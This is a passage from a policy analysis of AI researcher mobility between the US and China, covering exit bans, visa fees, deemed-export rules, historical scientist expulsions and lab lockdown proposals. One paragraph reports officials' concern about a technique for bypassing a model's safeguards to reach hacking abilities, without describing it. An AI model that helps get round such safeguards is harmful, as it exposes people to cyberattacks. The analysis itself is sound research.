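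DeepSeek could therefore probably continue without new recruits from the United States, though it would lose something. An American affiliation might mean a full doctorate or a short visit, and it doesn't show that a researcher knew the methods of a leading American company. Other Chinese companies may depend more on returning researchers, especially companies like Moonshot whose founders trained in the United States.

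### China's limits on leaving

China has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean site iNews24. It now reportedly restricts foreign travel by people at private AI companies too. Most of what we know about this comes from unnamed sources, and only one of the measures is a published regulation.

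The first reports came in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's models became famous, when The Information wrote that some of the company's employees had handed over their passports.

Meta wanted to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots and headquarters in Singapore. While reviewing the deal, Chinese officials reportedly barred the company's founders from leaving China. The government blocked the sale in April 2026, apparently because it was worried about losing advanced technology, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Buying a start-up is one way to hire a whole team, so the exit ban and the blocked sale both kept Meta from getting the founders' know-how.

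In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had to get official approval before travelling abroad, a restriction not tied to any particular deal. The reported motive was fear that Western companies would poach them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which reproduces an article from Canada's Globe and Mail. This requirement is weaker than a ban, but it lets officials stop a researcher from leaving without accusing them of anything.

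The published regulation works differently. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new border rules on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. As ABC News describes them, two clauses allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving on security grounds:

- A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning.
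- A citizen who breaks the rules on importing or exporting technology can face an exit ban if the violation endangers industrial or technological security.

Under both clauses, the authorities can stop an AI engineer from taking a job abroad only if they decide that the engineer has illegally exported technology. That could still be a broad power, because officials, like courts in trade-secret cases, would find it hard to tell an engineer's general skill from an employer's technology. The Globe and Mail article also describes the second clause as covering people whom officials only suspect of a violation.

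China's internet regulator said in September that the new rules target people who break the law in their cross-border dealings, not ordinary travellers. The state-run Global Times said the rules only tidy up existing ones and accused foreign media of spreading alarm. Some Beijing residents were still alarmed, and one told the Globe and Mail that colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before the rules took effect.

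Exit bans were already common. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group based in Spain, counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025 and estimates that their use has grown tenfold in five years. Most of these cases presumably had nothing to do with AI. The Chinese government does not publish the bans, and people often learn about one only when they try to leave, so nobody outside the government can say how many AI researchers it has stopped from leaving.

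In the latest report, on 28 September, Bloomberg said that officials had told some leading AI and chip specialists that their relatives also needed approval to travel. According to Jeong, the people affected include founders of major start-ups and heads of AI companies that the government considers strategically important. A researcher who is allowed to attend a conference abroad has a strong reason to come back if their spouse and children are kept in China. The requirement is known only from unnamed sources, and it is not among the exit-ban clauses that ABC News describes.

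Companies use rewards as well. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares in order to keep them.

### American visas and fees

American visa rules mostly affect researchers entering the country. A 2020 order by President Donald Trump suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home, tighter visa rules and the growth of China's own AI industry, but its figures don't show how much each contributes. In the Washington Post article, Ma called for repealing the 2020 order.

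Graduate students are an important source of new researchers. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American institutions, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed limiting foreign students' stays to four years unless they obtain an extension. Most doctorates take longer. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites a survey of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the country. Of these, 18 percent said they would definitely not have chosen to study in the United States under such a rule, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. Students may not act as they say they would, and Kraus notes that early data for 2025 showed a smaller drop in foreign enrolment than some observers had expected.

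After graduating, many foreign researchers need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. The government can issue 85,000 new ones a year under an annual cap, and employers register several times as many candidates. In September 2025 Trump announced a fee of $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, which led to a long legal fight:

- In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports.
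- In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
- In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265 on different legal grounds, as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system.
- In September the administration also renewed the original fee and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners, according to Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

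The proposed fee would apply only to visas under the annual cap. According to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, universities and certain nonprofit and government research organisations would not pay the fee because they are exempt from the cap. The fee would therefore make hiring foreign researchers more expensive for companies than for universities.

The fee would matter least to the leading companies. A company that offers a famous researcher $200 million would hardly notice another $103,265, but a start-up hiring a recent graduate might look for someone else. An analyst quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects restrictions in general to have a similar effect. Well-connected researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. The analyst says "the tacit layer" of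 knowledge then stops moving.

China's travel approvals reportedly make it harder for famous researchers and founders to leave, though they are the people who would find it easiest to get an American visa. American visa rules discourage junior Chinese researchers from coming. The two countries probably didn't intend their policies to complement each other, but both reduce a flow of talent that has mostly benefited the United States.

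### Deemed exports inside AI companies

A foreign researcher who gets a visa may still need a licence for some work. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. The rules do not normally treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a researcher with a green card can usually do the work without a licence.

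Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how this works in practice. Companies that handle controlled technology usually have a written plan for limiting access, screening and training staff, and protecting buildings and computers. Most employees never need controlled information. For those who do, exceptions cover some technology and nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so their employer must apply for a licence for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals technical data about weapons, which falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

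AI makes these rules harder to follow because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. Suppose a company tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon. If the model gives a correct and detailed answer, the employee running the test may have received controlled technology, even if the model itself is not controlled. The company cannot know this until it sees the answer. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies record what employees ask internal models and what the models produce, and that they keep some foreign staff away from tests designed to produce weapons information.

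### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign country or foreign person, including foreign people in the United States.

The order therefore covered Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as applying to all non-citizens on the staff, though under the usual definition employees with green cards would have kept their access. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities, so it turned off both models for all of them and stopped its foreign employees from using them. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

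The order does not seem to have been aimed at foreign researchers, but the deemed-export rule extended it to foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials had told it they were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case and that other companies' models could produce similar results. Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

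The Commerce Department removed the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days, too short to change the American lead much. Even if it had halved Anthropic's pace of research throughout, the company would have lost only nine days of progress. A permanent rule of the same kind would have been much more serious, because many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of them in 2023 had been born or educated in other countries.

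The order could also have a lasting effect on where researchers choose to work. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. No published count yet shows whether they have, and the Carnegie data cover authors at a 2025 conference, before the order.

Foreign researchers at other laboratories also had reason to worry. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. The idea did not appear in Trump's executive order on AI that June because companies objected. The letter to Anthropic revived fears of a ban by showing that the government could impose one on a single company overnight, without a law or general rule.

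The government has sent mixed signals. In a memorandum a week before the letter, the president had told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their best models, including by vetting staff. This help would make it easier for companies to keep employing foreigners in sensitive jobs. But the decision of 30 June applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it left unclear when foreign employees would need a licence to work with future models at Anthropic or anywhere else.

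## What happened to research when states expelled or investigated scientists?

Long before AI, governments drove out, investigated or cut off scientists they distrusted. Qian Xuesen's expulsion involved one famous person, but other cases affected whole professions. Economists could therefore compare the people or fields a government disrupted with similar ones it left alone.

### What Germany lost

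On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, the German government ordered the dismissal of Jews and political opponents from public employment, including university posts. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their jobs.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared this loss of scientists with the damage that Allied bombing later did to university buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output normally varies, and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

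The scientists who stayed did not become less productive, but their departments hired weaker replacements, and doctoral students in those departments did worse. A leading state that expels good researchers may therefore lose some of its ability to recruit and train others.

### What the United States gained

Chemists are the easiest group to trace after they emigrate, because chemical firms patent much of what they invent. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria lost their posts between 1933 and 1941, and that 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States.

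The researchers divided American chemical patents into 166 fields in which German or Austrian academics had patented. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these fields. The table shows the average number of patents American inventors obtained per field each year, excluding the émigrés' own.

| Fields | 1920–32 | 1933–70 |
|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| With patents only by other German or Austrian chemists | 218 | 249 |

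After adjusting for other differences between the fields, Moser and colleagues estimate that the émigrés raised American patenting in their fields by 31 percent. That estimate could be too high if the émigrés chose fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, the researchers used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when the chemists had no reason to plan for an American career, and the estimate rose to 71 percent.

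One explanation is that prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising American jobs. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking "too Jewish". Allowing each field to have its own earlier trend made the results less precise, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The increase came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Americans who already worked in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators, and the people who worked with those collaborators, also patented more for decades. A hired researcher can thus add to a country's research by attracting and training others, as well as by passing on know-how.

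America's gain was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the first dismissals in Germany. Germany's loss and America's gain both favoured the United States, but a race lasting a few years might end before most of such a gain arrived.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

More talent does not always mean more research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed.

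Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), relied on Soviet and American mathematicians having specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the collapse, Americans who worked on integral equations therefore gained new ideas and new competitors, while American statisticians gained few of either.

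Competition had the larger effect. The estimates imply that an American mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose fields had no relation to it. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers over the same period. Those in the overlapping fields also became less likely to write a highly cited paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, so total US output hardly grew.

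The difference from chemistry probably arose because universities had a fairly fixed number of jobs for mathematicians and journals had a fixed number of pages, while chemical invention had more room for newcomers. A country that takes in a rival's researchers therefore gains most if it also pays for more research posts.

The Soviet case also shows how much published knowledge can go unused when people cannot meet. English translations of Soviet journals had been appearing since 1949, but Americans often did not read them. In 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959, although English translations had already reported it. After 1990, American mathematicians cited old Soviet papers about 40 percent more than the earlier trend would have predicted. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked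 everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that a Soviet visitor knew the relevant methods.

### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and named universities among the places at risk. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Most of these cases were about failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, not spying.

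The government's record in court was poor. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review's database of the cases listed 148 defendants, including many outside universities. Only about a quarter had been convicted. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021, but prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to a Chinese talent programme, but prosecutors had not accused him of passing on secrets. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

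The department ended the programme under that name in February 2022. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, argued that it had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp edits the journal *Science* and speaks for the researchers' side, but Donovan (2026), who used to oversee research security at the White House, agrees in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that the government struggled to prove in court that people who hid Chinese ties were spying.

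The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, ran its own investigations from 2018. These usually confirmed the agency's suspicions, and universities found them unsupported in only 14 of 246 cases. In more than 60 percent of cases, the scientist left the job or lost the right to apply for NIH grants for a long period. Hidden ties were therefore a real problem, though hiding a second salary does not show that a scientist stole technology.

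### What the investigations did to research

The investigations also affected scientists whom nobody had accused. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output in medical and life-science journals fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to it fell by about 10 percent.

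The fall in citations may mean the work got worse or that other scientists became less willing to cite it. The pandemic might also have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries, but the decline began in 2019. In interviews, scientists described losing access to Chinese students, laboratories and equipment, and changing topics to avoid trouble.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. The first group's federal funding also fell by 17.5 percent relative to the second's. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the second. Some of those who stopped may have moved to companies and continued their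 research there.

Many scientists responded by changing fields. Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics protected funding for scientists in less sensitive fields, but not for those in the most affected ones, such as nanotechnology and electronics. This matters for a technology race because the scientists under most suspicion often work on the technologies a government most wants to lead in.

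These losses did not necessarily shrink the American lead over China. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the investigations also grew more slowly in China, relative to 48 other countries. The lead equals (p − s)/λ, where λ is China's rate of learning. If both countries' research slows by 5 percent and λ stays the same, the baseline lead shrinks from 6 months to 5.7. The investigations would lengthen the lead only if they reduced λ by more than 5 percent. They may have done so by discouraging joint work, but no study has measured their effect on λ.

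### Who left, and who went to China

Investigations can also send know-how to the follower by prompting scientists to leave. For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. According to *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary from SCCEI at Stanford University, 900 such scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent, so the number moving there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,760.

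Departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years as China spent more on science. We cannot tell how many of the later departures the investigations caused. Anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic probably also contributed.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, which may explain part of the fall in funding that Li and colleagues found. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm because worried people had more reason to answer.

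Most people who consider leaving stay. Simon (2026) reports in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that 83 percent of Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. That is only slightly below the historical share of about 90 percent.

China was also recruiting researchers from abroad. Its Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2008, offered them well-funded posts and soon added a branch for scientists under 40. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) found that the young scientists who accepted these offers were very good, but generally less accomplished than those who declined. After returning, the recruits published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger groups.

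China therefore missed many of the very best researchers, but it made those it recruited more productive. In the lead equation, most of this would raise the pace of China's own research (s). The result also suggests that the United States could keep some of these researchers by giving them their own laboratories sooner, which investigations would not do.

Donovan also argues that when an agency refuses to fund a researcher on security grounds, the researcher still has the idea and a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps in China. Donovan's main example besides Qian is Erdal Arıkan, who returned to Turkey for lack of American support and later invented a coding method that the Chinese company Huawei used in its 5G equipment. But Arıkan published the method, so Huawei could have read about it wherever he lived.

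### Cutting off an ally

The McMahon Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain, which had sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos during the war. Britain could no longer get American data, but it still had the scientists who had worked there.

The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test and three years after the first Soviet one. The cut-off probably caused some of this delay, since Britain had to work out for itself much that the Americans already knew about producing plutonium. But Britain was also nearly bankrupt and had to build its reactors from scratch.

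The act did not stop Britain from catching up. Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, about five years after the United States, so its lag had fallen by around two years without American help. The Los Alamos veterans had left before the Americans found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb, so they could not have brought the design home. In 1958 the two countries agreed to share nuclear information again.

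The main harm to the United States was that Britain, a close ally, spent a decade repeating American work. The United States also lost influence over the British programme. In 1949 the two governments discussed a joint programme in which the United States would have made most of the weapons. The talks collapsed after Britain discovered that Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

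### Fuchs and other insiders

The Fuchs case is the strongest argument for treating scientists as a security risk. Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933. British security officials had a report of his politics but cleared him for bomb work. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949, including the description of the plutonium bomb that Soviet designers set out to copy. He confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year prison sentence.

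In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had sped up the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which implies that spying saved it a similar or somewhat longer time. The American lead was about 49 months. If the committee was right, the lead would have been at least 67 months without the spies, so they shortened it by more than a quarter.

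Better vetting might have caught Klaus Fuchs. A ban on foreign scientists would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, John von Neumann, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, who were central to the American bomb project. It would not have stopped David Greenglass or Theodore Hall, who also spied at Los Alamos but were born in the United States.

More recent thefts have mostly involved company employees. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, of stealing formulas for coating the inside of drink cans in order to set up a rival business in China. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing secrets about the computer systems Google uses for AI. In both cases prosecutors could show that the employee had copied particular files, which they could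 rarely show in the cases against professors.

Donovan concludes that the government should worry less about universities and more about private companies, which develop most of the sensitive technology. Donovan wants officials to classify university research that is dangerous. This almost never happens now, partly because the main science agencies lack the authority to classify research themselves.

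Classifying research would not remove the risk that people take what they learn to another country. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) distinguishes the theft of trade secrets, which is illegal, from the know-how that every foreign student or visitor takes home, which is part of the purpose of international education. It also notes that about 58 percent of PhD-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad, so the country would lose much of its research capacity if it excluded them.

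### Open science and secret work

Most of the measured losses are in open science. Waldinger, Borjas and Doran, Jia and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all studied academics, using data on papers, citations or grants. Much of the damage from the American investigations came from scientists losing foreign partners. A company that keeps its methods secret has few such partners to lose, so the 10 percent fall in citations is a poor guide to how similar investigations would affect an AI laboratory.

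The patents that Moser and colleagues counted are closer to industrial work, but they are public documents that newcomers could learn from. Moser and colleagues left out physics because so much of the émigrés' work in that field was classified. The nuclear cases do concern secret work, but they are few, and historians have to guess what would have happened without the spying or the cut-off.

Some of these effects should also occur in secret laboratories, because they do not depend on publishing. A secret laboratory that dismisses its foreign staff still has to replace them, and if it has already hired the best people it could find, the replacements will probably be weaker. Staff who feel under suspicion can also look for work elsewhere. But a leak can harm a secret laboratory far more than a university department, which was going to publish its results anyway.

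## Would confining AI researchers lengthen the leader's lead?

Several writers have proposed restrictions on AI researchers because a leak can do so much damage to a secret laboratory. They disagree about whom to restrict and how much of a slowdown in research a country should accept.

### Four proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the strictest approach in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that the American lead depends on algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques companies use to build their models. Thousands of people at the leading companies knew the most important ones, and a Chinese company could try to hire any of them. But probably only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them closely. Some trading firms already keep secrets that an employee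 could explain to a competitor in an hour. Aschenbrenner wants government help, security clearances, work in sealed rooms and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" to keep out foreign intelligence services.

Aschenbrenner estimates that better techniques cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At that rate, the secrets would be worth that much only if the United States led in techniques by two to four years. A six-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.8. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to get years ahead if they kept their secrets and to lose that advantage if they didn't. The average American lead of seven months that Epoch AI found could mean that the secrets leaked, or that Chinese researchers worked out similar techniques themselves. Confining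 researchers would have helped only if the secrets leaked.

Later warnings have focused on spies and saboteurs. In July 2026 former officials asked Congress for more intelligence resources to protect AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Sabotage would slow the leader's research (p in the lead equation), but limits on researchers' careers would do little to prevent it.

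*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a lockdown might involve. Its five levels of security start with ordinary good practice. At the fourth level, a company restricts foreign travel, makes staff report relationships and screens them as they leave secure areas. At the fifth, nobody works remotely, staff may live on site, and nobody may work in more than one of the most secret areas. That last rule would especially hinder AI research, which often combines ideas from different areas. The paper does not recommend any particular level, because the right one depends on what a company's secrets are worth.

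Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose vetting people according to what they can access and how risky they are as individuals. Most employees would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, similarly asks for "a scalpel" instead of "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

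California law makes such vetting harder. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report, which could reveal what counterintelligence officials know. Just Security suggests that the government could handle the sensitive vetting and give companies only a recommendation. But even good vetting mainly catches people who might steal secrets or pass them to a foreign government. It does not stop an honest researcher from resigning and using the same judgement at a competitor, so it would reduce theft more than it would reduce researcher mobility.

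A third proposal combines tighter security with more immigration. Its supporters want the United States to be able to slow AI development without a rival overtaking it. They would offer more visas to draw researchers out of China, but require licences and background checks before Chinese nationals could work on the most advanced models. Newcomers without clearance could do related work, freeing others for the secret projects.

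In the lead equation, this could lengthen the lead by raising the leader's pace, lowering the follower's and reducing learning through movers. If p rose from 1 to 1.02, s fell from 0.7 to 0.68 and λ fell from 0.05 to 0.045, the baseline lead would grow from 6 months to 7.6. These changes are hypothetical, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gain. Researchers may not come if they can't do the most interesting work. More arrivals could also include more spies, though an intelligence service can manage only a limited number. Since about 83 percent of recent Chinese doctoral graduates already stay, most of the gain would have to come from people who now never leave China.

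Simon calls the fourth approach "smart openness". Universities and basic research would stay open by default, with strict safeguards only in clearly defined areas such as military AI and advanced chipmaking. The government would also pay for the staff and training universities need to apply the rules, because without that help they tend to block harmless work out of caution. Simon argues that broad exclusion would hurt the United States more than China, because American research depends on people from abroad. It would also give China more reason to train its own researchers, and Americans would know less about those researchers' work.

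Much of Simon's evidence concerns universities, which publish their results, so it is a weaker guide to what a secretive company should do. The proposals also conflict less than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner does not call for excluding people by nationality, and Simon accepts tight controls on sensitive work. They differ more over how much know-how leaks and how much research the precautions would prevent.

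### What happens to a six-month lead?

In the baseline example of the lead equation, stopping all movement lengthens the lead from 6 months to 10, but side effects can undo most or all of that gain.

| Situation | p | s | λ | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 6 months |
| Movement stops | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 10 months |
| Movement stops and the leader slows down | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 6.7 months |
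| Movement stops, the leader slows down and excluded researchers speed up the follower | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 5 months |
| Movement stops at no cost to research, but the follower learns more in other ways | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 7.5 months |

If stopping movement slows the leader by more than 12 percent, the lead shrinks. This threshold depends heavily on how much of the follower's learning comes from movers, which is 40 percent in the example. If movers supplied only 10 percent, a slowdown of just over 3 percent would shorten the lead.

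Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would do better with 90 percent of its research speed than with secrets that rivals steal instantly. But American companies have kept a lead of several months without a lockdown, so the alternative to a lockdown is not a lead of zero. A lockdown could still be worth a 10 percent slowdown if it also stopped hacking and careless talk. If it cut λ to 0.02, the lead would settle at 10 months with a 10 percent slowdown and at 5 months with a 20 percent slowdown. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security good enough to stop a determined state would slow research a lot. Neither estimate of the slowdown is based on measurement.

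Of the numbers in the table, only the starting lead of six months is close to anything measured. The evidence for the other numbers is weaker:

- **The leader's slowdown to 0.9.** Waldinger's study of German universities supports the direction, since departments that lost scientists produced less. The size is a guess.
- **The follower's gain to 0.75.** More scientists of Chinese descent left the United States for China after 2018, and young scientists whom China recruited from abroad published more. Nobody has converted either finding into a pace of research.
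- **The growth of other channels to 0.04.** Chinese companies use distillation partly to make up for missing chips, so they might also use it to make up for missing recruits. No study has tested this.
- **The share of learning that comes from movers.** This is the most important guess, because it determines how much a restriction can achieve.

Expert opinion suggests people are an important source of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who consistently put human sources ahead of other threats. They thought even an amateur could plausibly get secrets from a former employee. But they were judging how feasible a leak is, not how many months it would save a follower.

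Restrictions could also appear to work for years before they backfired. Suppose movement stops now, but the leader's slowdown and the follower's gain begin only after two years. By then the lead has grown to about 8 months. It then shrinks towards 5, but takes another three years to fall back to 6. Officials who judged the policy in its third or fourth year would see a longer lead and might conclude that the policy had done no harm.

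### Limits on changing jobs, entering and leaving

Noncompetes and no-poach pacts between American companies barely change what Chinese companies learn, but they may slow American research. If the pace of American research fell by 14 percent, as corporate patents did in Reinmuth and Rockall's study, and China's pace did not change, the baseline lead over China would shrink from 6 months to 3.2 months. The leading company might still pull further ahead of its American rivals. Domestic moves do pose one risk to the national lead, because a foreign recruiter has more people to approach when employees at five companies know a secret.

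Limits on entry affect the lead over whichever country the researchers work in instead. A Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa may stay in China and speed up research there, or may go to Canada or Britain and shorten the American lead over an ally. Entry limits also eventually reduce what other countries learn from researchers who leave the United States, but this benefit comes later than the loss, because researchers have to learn something in the United States before they can take it elsewhere.

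Of the three, only limits on leaving directly stop people from carrying the leader's know-how to a foreign follower. The United States has tried something close to this with its 2022 rule against Americans supporting advanced chipmaking in China. A broader rule for AI could also discourage people from coming, since foreign researchers may hesitate to take a job that could keep them from going home. An exit limit would then slow the leader in the same way as an entry limit.

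When the follower restricts exit, the lead can shrink instead. China's travel approvals, for example, keep its researchers from joining American companies. Suppose the leader has been hiring from the follower, so that p is 1.1, s is 0.6 and the lead is 10 months. A ban that brought both paces back to the baseline would cut the lead to 6 months. The ban might also slow the follower's learning, because researchers who cannot travel miss conferences and conversations with people at the leading companies.

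### Hiring compared with distillation, theft and chips

Restricting researchers' movement leaves the other channels open, and some of these may be more important. The Reuters review that AsiaOne published found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they stay close. It can replace some stages of development, such as producing training data, but a company still needs researchers who can turn the data into a good model.

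Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports that view. The Information reports that this open model came first on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them, though first place on one leaderboard doesn't rule out that distillation helped. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credits Moonshot's small, very talented team with making up for much of its shortage of computing power.

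China's commerce ministry also denies that Chinese companies rely on distillation. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry cites how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. This is weak evidence, because a company can distil an older American model while it waits for the next one.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without needing the team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, so they are hard but not impossible to copy unnoticed. By contrast, Toner says that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to another.

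In the lead equation, stealing the leader's best model cuts the lead to zero at once. If nothing else changes, the lead then grows back to about 2.7 months after a year and eventually to 6 months. A recruit usually narrows the lead less at first. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a follower can use a stolen technique in every model it builds afterwards, if it has enough chips, data and engineers.

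Chips are the channel for which a follower has given something like an estimate in months. As The Business Times reported from unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the six months between its major releases to at least double if it loses the Nvidia chips it uses abroad. That could mean two different things for the lead:

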